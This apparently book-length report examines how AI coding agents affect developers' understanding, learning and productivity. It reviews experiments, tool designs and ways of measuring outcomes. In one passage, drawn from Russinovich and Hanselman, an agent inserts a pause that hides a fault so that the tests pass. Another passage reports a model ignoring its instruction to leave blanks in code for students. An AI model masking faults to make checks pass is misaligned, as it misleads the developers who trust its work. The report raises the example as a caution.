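An explanation scores 1 if it only restates the code, 2 if it names one relevant feature, and 3 if it connects cause and effect. For code that enrols a student in a course, an explanation would score 3 if it said that the program waits for the database to confirm before changing the list, so that the screen and the database agree. Explanations that also deal with unusual cases score 4 or 5.

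Sankaranarayanan tested the gate on 78 undergraduates and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web interfaces. They had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI and the gate. He then switched off the AI for everyone, put a bug in each person's program, and gave them 30 minutes to find and fix it.

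| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 12 automatic tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups' programs scored about the same, with no significant difference. But 77% of the people with unrestricted AI failed the repair, compared with 39% of those with the gate and 31% of those who had built the program by hand. Building took 16 minutes longer with the gate than with unrestricted AI. The median participant spent 14.2 minutes in the gate, and people met it between six and seven times each, so one explanation took about two minutes.

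Those figures allow a rough estimate of when such a gate saves time. It raised the chance of a successful repair by 38 percentage points and took 16 minutes. If a developer has a one in ten chance of having to repair the code without AI, the gate saves her time only if a failed repair would set her back more than about seven hours. The estimate ignores anything she learns that helps her on other projects.

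### How much the gate result supports

Sankaranarayanan planted the fault by removing the instructions that made the program wait for the database, along with the code that undid a change on the screen if saving it failed. A course then appeared to be added but vanished when the user refreshed the page. The gate's question had always been about state updates, so its users had rehearsed the topic of the test. The experiment is good evidence that explaining how a piece of code works helps people repair that piece. It provides little evidence about faults the question didn't cover, so the choice of question is as important as the decision to ask one.

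The gate's users also spent 16 more minutes with their programs, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that the slowdown itself may have helped. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) shows how to separate the two explanations. In that essay-writing study, one group unlocked the AI's help by developing their own drafts. Each person in another group was matched with someone in the first and got help at the same times, regardless of their own writing. A similar study of programming would delay some people's code insertions by two minutes without asking them anything.

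The comparison with the people who worked by hand is less reliable, because they ran out of time with 42% of the requirements met and so may have had less code to search. Everyone attempted the repair immediately after building, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation still helps a month later.

Of the people who used the gate, 72% at first called it annoying or an obstacle, but 64% of those who then repaired the fault said it was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan tried to prevent evasion by having the extension revert code that people put directly into the file, intercept saves, and watch the disk for changes made by other routes. At work, a developer could uninstall it or have another chatbot write the explanation.

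She could also type a meaningless explanation. In the experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names of variables, and one participant known for such answers failed the repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents, warns that a required step may improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. It recommends interrupting the developer when she accepts a change, not during earlier steps.

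### Optional questions beside the work

Mehra, Suri and their colleagues at Accenture took the opposite approach. In *Agents That Teach* (2026), they argue that developers used to learn as a by-product of solving problems, and that a tool can bring some of this back without ever blocking them. They propose six principles. A learning opportunity should be:

- contextual, meaning tied to the code the agent has just changed;
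- grounded in the agent's reasoning, including the alternatives it considered, and not only in the finished code;
- ambient, so that it waits in a side panel until the developer chooses to look;
- selective, because a tool that comments on everything trains people to ignore it;
- adaptive to what this developer already knows;
- closed-loop, meaning that the tool checks whether she learned anything and uses the answer to decide what to show next.

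Their prototype, SHIELD, works alongside Claude Code in the VS Code editor. Suppose a payment service sometimes fails to deliver a notification, and the agent makes the code wait longer after each failed attempt, plus a small random delay. SHIELD has the agent record why it did this and what else it considered. SHIELD also keeps a "concept map" of the ideas the developer has shown she knows. If the technique isn't on the map, SHIELD adds a question about its key insight to a queue, and she answers when she likes. If her answer shows only partial understanding, SHIELD generates a short lesson, checks her understanding again, and updates the map.

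The design avoids most of what people disliked about the gate, but it has weaknesses. The agent's account of its reasons may be plausible but wrong, in which case the lesson will be wrong too. SHIELD can build its first map from code the developer wrote herself, but developers who delegate most of their work write less and less code themselves. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback on demonstrations inside Accenture but have not yet run a user study.

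Developers may skip an AI tool's explanations to get to its code. In *Flowcode*, Tseng, Seoror and colleagues (2026) observed this in a programming environment for students learning to make web animations. A model answered the students' questions with an explanation and code with blanks for them to fill in. In a pilot with seven students, the tool inserted the code into the editor automatically, and the students went straight to it. When they did open an explanation, they often scrolled past it to the code at the bottom.

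Tseng and colleagues then made the explanations harder to skip. The new version revealed one step at a time, stopped inserting code automatically, and had no copy button. Of nine students who tried it, eight clicked through the steps, and one said that without the copy button she read the code line by line. The students generally liked the change, but clicking through the steps doesn't prove that they read them, and the study didn't test what they had learned.

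Flowcode suggests a compromise between blocking developers until they read an explanation and letting them skip it. The tool can make reading the explanation the easiest way to reach the code. For most code, this is probably enough. Blocking steps are better kept for the few changes that the developer would personally have to repair or be accountable for, for the same reason that permission prompts work best when they are rare.

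Clearer presentation can also help developers understand a program without quizzes. *Code Semantic Zooming* (2025) compared Claude Code with CodeZoom, a tool meant to present a codebase in a form that is easier to understand than source code. Sixteen participants each answered two questions about the program they had just made with each tool, such as which algorithm it used to play a game automatically. They got 18 of 32 answers right after using CodeZoom and 3 of 32 after using Claude Code, and rated the tools about equally usable. Two factual questions are a narrow test, but the gap is large, so designers should try a clearer display before adding a quiz.

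### Learning modes in shipped tools

Claude Code includes two modes meant to teach. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes an Explanatory style, in which Claude does the whole task and adds short notes on why it made its choices. In the Learning style, Claude adds these notes too, but leaves some of the code for the developer. It writes the routine parts and stops at a design decision, such as how to handle errors or which of several valid approaches to take for a business rule. It then marks where a few lines should go with the comment `TODO(human)`, explains what to weigh, and waits for the developer to write them.

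This is a sensible division of effort, because the developer makes the decisions and skips the typing. But an output style is an instruction to the model, and nothing enforces it. It also doesn't apply to most subagents, the separate agents that Claude starts for part of a task.

Flowcode shows how such instructions can fail. Its model was supposed to leave blanks in every piece of code, but in the pilot it gave complete code to five of the seven students, and to one of them 24 times. Some of the blanks it did leave were for trivial values, such as an animation's duration. Tseng and colleagues had to expand the instructions from 314 words to 2,724, and even then the model sometimes returned complete code. They used GPT-4o, and current models follow instructions better.

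ChatGPT's study mode asks the learner guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. *Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, reports that nobody had evaluated whether study mode or Claude Code's two styles close the gap in understanding that AI-assisted programming leaves.

The available trials concern subjects other than programming. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study with over 300 college students. Those given study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students using ordinary online resources, but showed no distinguishable difference in neuroscience. Some students had technical problems that cut their study time. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a similar feature in Google's Gemini. For eight weeks,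 48 mathematics classrooms either used it in half of their weekly lessons or continued with standard teaching.

Both trials compared guided AI with ordinary study. A developer's alternative is an agent that writes the code, so she needs to know whether guided AI teaches more than unrestricted AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises an experiment in high school mathematics that compared the two. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Students whose AI tutor gave only hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were about the same as those of students who had studied without AI. Shen and Tamkin's ten most careful AI users also did roughly as well as people who worked without AI.

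### Different questions for experts and novices

All participants in the gate experiment were new to React. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate might be pure overhead for an expert, who already has the understanding it is meant to build. Educational researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hold back more advanced people.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers that supports the same conclusion. After working with AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the control group. A tool's design or a mentor's attention could therefore make the most difference for juniors.

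Experience does not guarantee attention, however. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers who had used a coding agent mostly described what happens when everything goes right, and showed little analysis of its process or output. An expert may not need to explain what a loop does, but she can still benefit from having to think about how the code could fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking the reviewer to name the failure she expects before she sees the test results. This takes her seconds, and she learns something if the results surprise her.

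Expertise also varies by area. The developer of the booking service has handled time zones for ten years but is a beginner with the new date library. A tool that chose its questions by job title would ask her questions at the wrong level in one of these areas.

Developers should be asked beginner questions less often as they improve. Sankaranarayanan leaves the study of this gradual reduction to future work, so the schedules in the next three cases are based on judgement, not experiment.

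### Case one: a throwaway script

Suppose the sales team wants to know by three o'clock how many bookings each town had last month. The agent can write the entire script and run it in a sandbox on a copy of the data. Nobody will maintain the code, so the developer gains little from explaining it, and a gate would waste her time.

She should still predict one result before she looks at the output. If she knows that the service takes about 9,000 bookings a month and the script reports 4,500, she can tell that it has probably left out half of them, perhaps those made by telephone. The prediction takes ten seconds and teaches her nothing about programming, but it is the easiest check for somebody who isn't going to read the code.

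There is nothing to fade here, and the effort may have to increase, because throwaway scripts often stay in use. Once somebody schedules this one to run every Monday, or the finance team starts to rely on its totals, it needs a proper review and a person who can explain how it counts a cancelled booking. A team can use a simple trigger for this extra effort, such as someone adding the script to the shared repository.

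### Case two: a junior's first task in a new library

Suppose a junior developer's first task is to show each customer's next booking on the account page, using a date library he has never used before. An agent could finish the task in a few minutes, but he would learn more about prompting the agent than about using the library.

When a developer is building a booking page to learn a date library, the AI can install the library, write the page's boilerplate, set up the tests and correct his syntax, since struggling with these would teach him little about dates. He should write the calls to the library himself. He can ask the AI how the library represents a time zone, but he shouldn't ask it to write the call. Before he runs each call, he writes down the result he expects. For a London booking at nine on Monday 19 October 2026, he might predict that adding a week and adding 168 hours give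 the same answer. When he runs the code, he will see that they differ by an hour because the clocks go back on 25 October, and he will probably remember the reason.

When he gets an error, he should spend 15 minutes trying to resolve it before asking for help, because people seem to learn to debug by working through errors. At the end, he explains the calculation to a senior colleague. She can ask a follow-up question, which makes it harder for him to get by with a copied explanation.

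The task might take him three hours instead of half an hour, so the extra effort has to decrease over time. The best signal for when to reduce it is the accuracy of his predictions. Once he gets about nine in ten right over several tasks, the agent can write the calls, and he explains only the functions that are new to him. After that he can delegate as his colleagues do, and write one such change by hand each month. If his predictions start to fail again, perhaps because he has moved to another part of the service, the questions should resume for that part.

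### Case three: the time-zone rule

The rule that a weekly nine o'clock booking stays at nine shows a limit of the Explanation Gate. Suppose the agent writes code that adds 168 hours, and the developer explains that "it adds 168 hours to the start time, so that the next booking falls exactly one week later". This explanation connects cause and effect, so it could well score 3 and pass. She has understood the code, but the code breaks the rule when the clocks change. A judge that sees only the code and her explanation cannot detect this.

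Here a prediction is a better test than an explanation. The agent can gather the facts and prepare the test cases, and the developer decides the rule. As in her review of the date library, she then writes down the expected start times before she sees any results, because she is likely to find the agent's answers reasonable if she sees them first. She does this for four bookings: one across each clock change, one in an ordinary week, and one for a customer whose country does not change its clocks. She also records the rule and the reason for it in a sentence or two beside the code.

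She still needs this step despite her expertise, because it helps her remember a promise that even a good programmer could forget. But nobody has to think about the promise as often once her four predictions become permanent tests. After that, the agent can change the surrounding code without asking questions, and the tool stops for her only if a change touches those tests or the rule itself.

Shortly before the clocks change each spring and autumn, a colleague can spend five minutes predicting the same four times without looking them up. If he gets them wrong, the team learns that only one person understands the rule, while she is still there to explain it.

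### What a team can set

These cases suggest defaults that depend on how well a developer knows the code in question and how much harm a mistake would do.

| | New to this code or library | Knows it well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little at stake | Writes the parts that involve a decision; can skip the questions | Delegates without questions |
| Hard to undo, or affects customers | Writes the key parts and explains them to a colleague | Predicts the results and the likeliest failure before seeing the tests |

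In Claude Code, a project's settings override a developer's personal default. If a team turns on the Learning style in the shared project settings, it also slows down the experts, unless they switch it off, which takes one command. It makes more sense to turn it on in each newcomer's own settings. For a step that nobody may skip, such as recording a prediction before changing the repeating bookings, Anthropic recommends a hook.

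A setting is not enough for some critical code. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, in which changes to around 335 critical systems required a two-person review and formal documentation and approval. *Vibe Coding* also argues that AI-assisted coding reduces understanding least when the person involved knows enough to verify the output.

Teams can also schedule regular practice without AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among ordinary users, stronger signs were associated with smaller gains in skill, by about 6% of the average gain. But among users who had started in the AI era and reached a major contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards the same pattern was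 associated with higher team scores.

Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that their records look alike until they have to work without it. The evidence is only correlational, and a programmer who simply improves will also solve more problems at the first attempt. Still, it supports the modest conclusion that work finished with AI does not show whether a developer can manage alone, so teams should give developers some occasions to find out by working without it.

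No study shows how much practice a programmer needs to keep a skill. Two hours every two weeks would take 2.5% of working time, which seems a reasonable place to start. That time is best spent on debugging, since developers have to do it when an agent fails. A colleague can plant a fault in a copy of the service for the developer to find without AI. The exercise should not affect her pay or promotion, or she will have a reason to avoid the hard faults.

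Junior developers need mentors as well as tool settings. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman propose that companies keep hiring juniors, accept that they reduce a team's output at first, and pair them with trained senior "preceptors", who would each guide three to five learners for at least a year. In one of their examples, a program crashed because two operations ran in the wrong order, and an agent inserted a pause that hid the fault without removing it. A beginner who saw the tests pass might have accepted this change.

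They also want coding assistants to have a mode for juniors that coaches before it generates code, and to let preceptors read juniors' chats with the AI. The chats would show preceptors exactly where a junior is confused. But juniors might be reluctant to ask embarrassing questions if preceptors can read them, so a team should at least tell juniors who reads their chats and let them choose what to share.

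The schedule has to include time for all of this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that adding a compulsory step while keeping an impossible deadline may leave people less time to think about the cases that matter most. If the junior's task takes three hours with the predictions and the plan allows one hour, he will enter whatever predictions get him to the next screen.

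## Measuring whether an integration works

A team may have its agent stop for review after every unit of work, or ask developers to predict a result before they see it, and be wrong about whether the change helps. Measuring speed alone isn't enough, because a setup that makes developers faster may also leave the team with code that nobody understands. Four outcomes cover most of what matters: the time a job takes, the quality of the code when someone next has to change it, developers' understanding, and the errors they catch. Each has a usable measure, but that measure can also mislead.

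| Outcome | Usable measure | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Developer hours per finished task, including review and rework | Developers keep some tasks out of the comparison |
| Quality later on | Hours a different developer needs for the next change to the same code | Some faults take months to appear |
| Understanding | Questions about the code a week after the merge, with the tool off | People who already knew the subject score well under any setup |
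| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that reviewers find | Reviewers who reject everything score 100% |

### Timing tasks with and without AI

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of how AI affects programming speed. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the paper's abstract.

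Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

Choosing the tasks for AI at random is the strength of this design, because developers might otherwise have picked the easy ones, which would have made the AI tasks look fast even if AI didn't help. But the result comes from developers who knew their code very well and used tools that are now several generations old.

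METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but says its data are an unreliable signal of how much faster.

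### The tasks that developers keep out

The second trial became unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Those are the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is.

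Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish by hand were unusually short, which again makes AI look slower. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept tedious work.

Agents made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. A developer who starts an agent and then works on something else has to decide how much of the next half hour belongs to each task. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded times were not always for equivalent work.

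METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum analysis, tested how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. The trial as a whole showed a speed-up of about 6%, and the analysis estimated about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. This does not establish the true figure, but it suggests that the missing tasks would have to be very unusual to turn a small measured gain into a threefold gain.

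METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, every participant had the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and eight hours of active human time to do it. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

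Nobody in that pilot could withhold a task or was required to work without AI. The drawback is that the pilot doesn't show how AI compares with working by hand. This is a good trade for most teams, because few are still deciding whether to use AI at all. They are choosing between two models, or between two ways of working with the same one. The design needs a job with an obvious score, such as a script's running time, and much of programming has none.

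### What developers believe about their own speed

A survey is far cheaper than a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

A large speed-up may add little value, because people take on different work when it becomes quicker to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so she reports a large speed-up, but she would never have built it by hand because the dashboard matters little to her project.

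A threefold speed-up means a task takes 67% less time, whereas METR's second trial measured reductions of 18% and 4%. Part of the gap may be real, since the survey came later and its respondents had newer models. But METR also has reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

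Records of what an agent did are less subjective, but they cover only the work people chose to give it. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code saved them in January 2026, and found factors of about 1.5 to 13. It treats these as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Suppose the tasks a developer gives to an agent would have filled 30% of her week, and she now does them ten times as fast. The same week's work takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the time, so overall she is only 1.37 times as fast.

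### Two years of logs

People may also not notice how their work has changed. JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) compares the editor logs of 800 developers from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant at least once a month from April 2024, and the other half had never used it. Separately, JetBrains asked 62 professional developers what they thought AI had changed.

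| What the logs counted | Trend for AI users | Trend for non-users | What surveyed developers believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | Up almost 600 a month | Up 75 a month | Over 80% felt more productive |
| Deletions and undos | Up about 100 a month | Up about 7 a month | Half saw no change in how much they edited, and about 40% saw an increase |
| Returns to the editor from another window | Up about 6 a month | Down about 7 a month | About half saw no change in switching between tasks |
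| Debugging sessions started | No significant change | Slight fall | Almost half thought their code had improved |

The clearest mismatch between the logs and the survey was in editing. AI users deleted and undid much more code over time, yet half of the surveyed developers had noticed no change. The 62 people in the survey were not the 800 in the logs, so this does not show that any individual was mistaken. METR's first trial is stronger evidence that individuals can be mistaken, because it compared developers' beliefs with their own recorded times.

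Activity counts from the logs are also easy to mistake for measures of productivity. JetBrains uses characters typed as a proxy for productivity, but a developer who lets an agent write a whole feature types almost nothing. The JetBrains researchers say they were looking for patterns over time, not causes. Developers who adopted the assistant may have been writing more code every year anyway.

### Counting merged pull requests

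Most companies already count merged pull requests, so they can compare the counts before and after they introduce a tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, made this comparison carefully at Microsoft, which gave its engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI around the start of 2026.

Everyone's output might have changed that spring for other reasons, so the researchers needed to estimate what the adopters would have done without the tools. They counted as adopters the engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and had recently been merging code. They then drew a sample of engineers who never used either tool and divided them at random into ten groups. Using data from the 461 days before the rollout, they fitted a statistical model of how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the ten groups.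 They then applied the model to the groups' output after the rollout to project what the adopters would have merged without the tools.

The adopters merged 24.0% more than the projection over the next 115 days, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues applied the same method to a false rollout date in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero.

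That check makes it unlikely that the method produces false gains, but it cannot rule out another cause that began in January, when the tools arrived. Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. Someone about to start a large coding project had more reason to try an agent that week, and would have merged more code even without it.

A second analysis compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This comparison controls for lasting differences between engineers but not for differences between weeks, since an engineer will both use the tools more and merge more in a week of coding than in a week of meetings. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

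The engineers already had Copilot's suggestions, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to those tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. They disclose this, and it is a reason for caution about their finding that the gain was about twice as large in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI as in weeks when they used Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's own habits better.

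A more basic weakness is that developers can merge more pull requests without doing more work. The plan for the date library sensibly split one job into five units. That makes five pull requests where there might have been one, which this measure would show as a fivefold gain.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times, comparing changes in early adopters with changes in companies that adopted late or not at all. After companies introduced agents, their developers merged or submitted 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects recorded in the companies' work-tracking systems did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

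Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Finished tasks are therefore a better measure of speed than pull requests, although teams can split tasks as well as pull requests. To check whether task size had changed, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found that the average predicted time had stayed the same.

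Lines of code are an even worse measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. By his calculation, coding agents had at least doubled the researchers' total output, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that a line written in 2026 is as good and as concise as an earlier one, which is doubtful because agents in the test on SWE-bench Verified consistently wrote longer changes than the reference solutions.

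### Code that somebody else has to extend

A change that was quick to write may take longer to modify later. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* by having one group of developers write code and another extend it. Of the 151 people who finished, 95% were professionals.

Borg and colleagues started with a deliberately untidy Java web application for finding recipes, with about 2,000 lines of code. In the first phase, developers added a filter for total cooking time, either with AI assistants or without. In the second, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs and asked them to add a filter for cost per serving without AI. If AI had made the code harder to work with, the developers who inherited AI-assisted code should have needed more time.

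In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Developers who then inherited AI-assisted code finished slightly sooner than those who inherited code written without AI, but the difference was not significant. Their code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 that checks for at least 25 known signs of confusing code and deducts points for them. That difference was significant only when the original developer habitually used AI.

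The second phase provides stronger evidence for its result than the first. Developers in the first phase chose whether to work with AI, so the two groups differed in more than their tools, and the AI group had fewer people with advanced Java skills. Random assignment in the second phase made the developers who inherited the code comparable, but not those who first wrote it. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill and experience with AI, but this may not capture every difference that affected the results.

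The trial was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase and got 75. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the completion times are people's own estimates. The tools date from late 2024, before most developers used agents. The result is reassuring about one small change to a small recipe application, but it can hardly show what happens to a large system after two years of AI-written changes.

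A quality score can mislead. One participant used AI as heavily as possible and added 10,788 lines to the 2,000-line application. The program got the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase because the score is an average over files and the new files were tidy, but its maintainers have more than six times as much code to look after as before. A few such cases also distort averages. AI users added a mean of 643 lines and the others 216, but the median AI user added 123 lines and the median developer without AI added 166.

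A team can borrow the central idea without running a formal trial. When a developer changes code that a colleague wrote with an agent, she records how long the change takes and whether it breaks anything. The team compares this with similar changes to code from other setups. She should use her usual tools, because Borg and colleagues banned AI in the second phase, so their results apply to unaided developers, and in late 2026 the next change will usually involve an agent too.

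The share of changes a team later reverses is easier to collect, but it misses errors nobody has noticed yet. JetBrains also cites a study in which developers deleted almost a fifth of the AI code they had accepted. A low deletion rate would not prove the code is good either, since people also leave code alone when they are afraid to touch it.

### Planning a trial for the booking service

Suppose the company behind the booking service has 12 developers and is comparing two setups. In the current one, the agent carries out a whole plan and returns one pull request. In the other, it stops for review after each unit. Both use AI, so nobody has a strong reason to avoid either one.

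Before starting, the team writes down what it will measure, how long the trial will last, and which result would make it switch setups. Otherwise it will be tempted to search the data afterwards for something that improved. If the setups do not differ and the team compares them on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 19% for four measures.

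This planning also shows which questions the trial cannot answer. METR's first trial used 246 tasks, and its confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a team with about 60 tasks that vary as much should expect an interval twice as wide, and could not tell a 10% slowdown from a 10% speed-up. The team might therefore decide to switch if reviewers catch clearly more errors, unless tasks take 50% longer.

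Randomising by task makes sense for measuring speed and errors caught. The developer writes a description of the task before drawing a setup at random, so that she cannot shape the task to suit the setup. Each developer works in both setups, which cancels out the differences between fast and slow people. The team counts the task under the setup she drew even if she gave up halfway. Otherwise, the hardest tasks would be missing from the record of whichever setup failed on them.

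Measuring understanding requires randomising by developer, because what a developer learns in one task carries over to the next. With only 12 people, one unusually strong developer can shift the average of a group of six. The team can reduce this problem by pairing developers who know the code about equally well and assigning one member of each pair to each group by coin toss. Even then, the team can detect only a large difference with six pairs.

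Every week, each developer lists the tasks they kept out of the trial. Suppose 40 tasks went in and the new setup took 10% less time, while ten tasks of similar length stayed out. If the new setup would have saved no time on those ten, the true saving across all 50 is 8%. If it would have halved the time they took, the saving is (40 × 10% + 10 × 50%) / 50 = 18%. The list lets evaluators estimate a range for the bias from leaving tasks out, and developers' reasons for holding tasks back are often informative too.

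Developers should record the hours they spend on a task, including review and later corrections, separately from the elapsed time until the task is finished. An agent can halve the hours spent without changing the elapsed time, as one did in Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues' comparison of Copilot with an agent.

### Planting errors and testing understanding

Real errors are a poor basis for measuring review because the team learns only about the ones somebody eventually finds, whereas it knows how many errors it planted. Borg and colleagues put a defect in their recipe application but told the participants about it, so their trial doesn't measure what share of defects reviewers catch.

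One colleague, who does no reviewing during the trial, takes correct changes from the agent and adds a single error to some of them. The errors should resemble those the team has met before, such as a missing condition, a weakened test or a weekly booking that moves by an hour. She keeps a private list of the errors. To prevent them from shipping, she works in a copy of the repository or sets up an automatic check that stops the altered branches from merging.

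The developers should know that the trial includes planted errors, but not when or where. Telling them is fairer, but it probably makes them more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high. This distorts the difference between the two setups less than it distorts either rate, provided the developers are equally alert in both.

Most of the changes in the test should be sound. If developers review 60 sound changes and reject six, their false alarm rate is 10%. A setup that doubles both the errors caught and the false alarms may only have made developers more suspicious. Wang and colleagues measure verifiability as the share of correct verdicts, which reflects both errors caught and false alarms, but a high score can hide missed errors. If one change in 20 is faulty, a developer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

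To test understanding, a colleague asks each developer about code she merged a week earlier, with the AI switched off and the code open. Unlike some of the quizzes in the experiments on learning, the questions should not test memory. The colleague might ask what would happen to a customer's booking if a certain line changed, or where the developer would look if the confirmation email showed the wrong time. Asking a few questions about the same part of the service before the trial shows how much the developer already knew. Whoever marks the answers should not know which setup she used.

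### Reading the result

Suppose developers using the current setup catch 12 of 30 planted errors, which is 40%. Another 30 errors of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different number, so the team needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With p as the share caught, n as the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.4 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.411

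half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.165

The interval runs from about 25% to 58%, assuming the 30 results are independent. If three people reviewed ten errors each and one of them did unusually badly, the true uncertainty is larger.

Even an interval this wide is enough to answer some questions. If the team had hoped that review would catch 80% of errors, the upper end is still far too low, so the team should not rely on review alone to protect the migration.

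A test with 30 planted errors in each setup provides little evidence about which setup is better. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 30 errors (60%) when the agent stops after each unit, and 12 of 30 (40%) in the other setup. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +45, so chance could explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the team would need nearly 100 planted errors in each setup. It can collect them over several months or share the work with other teams that use the same tools.

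The average catch rate can also hide which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Suppose that, of the first 30 errors, developers caught 11 of the 15 ordinary coding slips but only one of the 15 that broke a business rule. In that case, writing the business rules into tests would help more than asking everyone to review more carefully.
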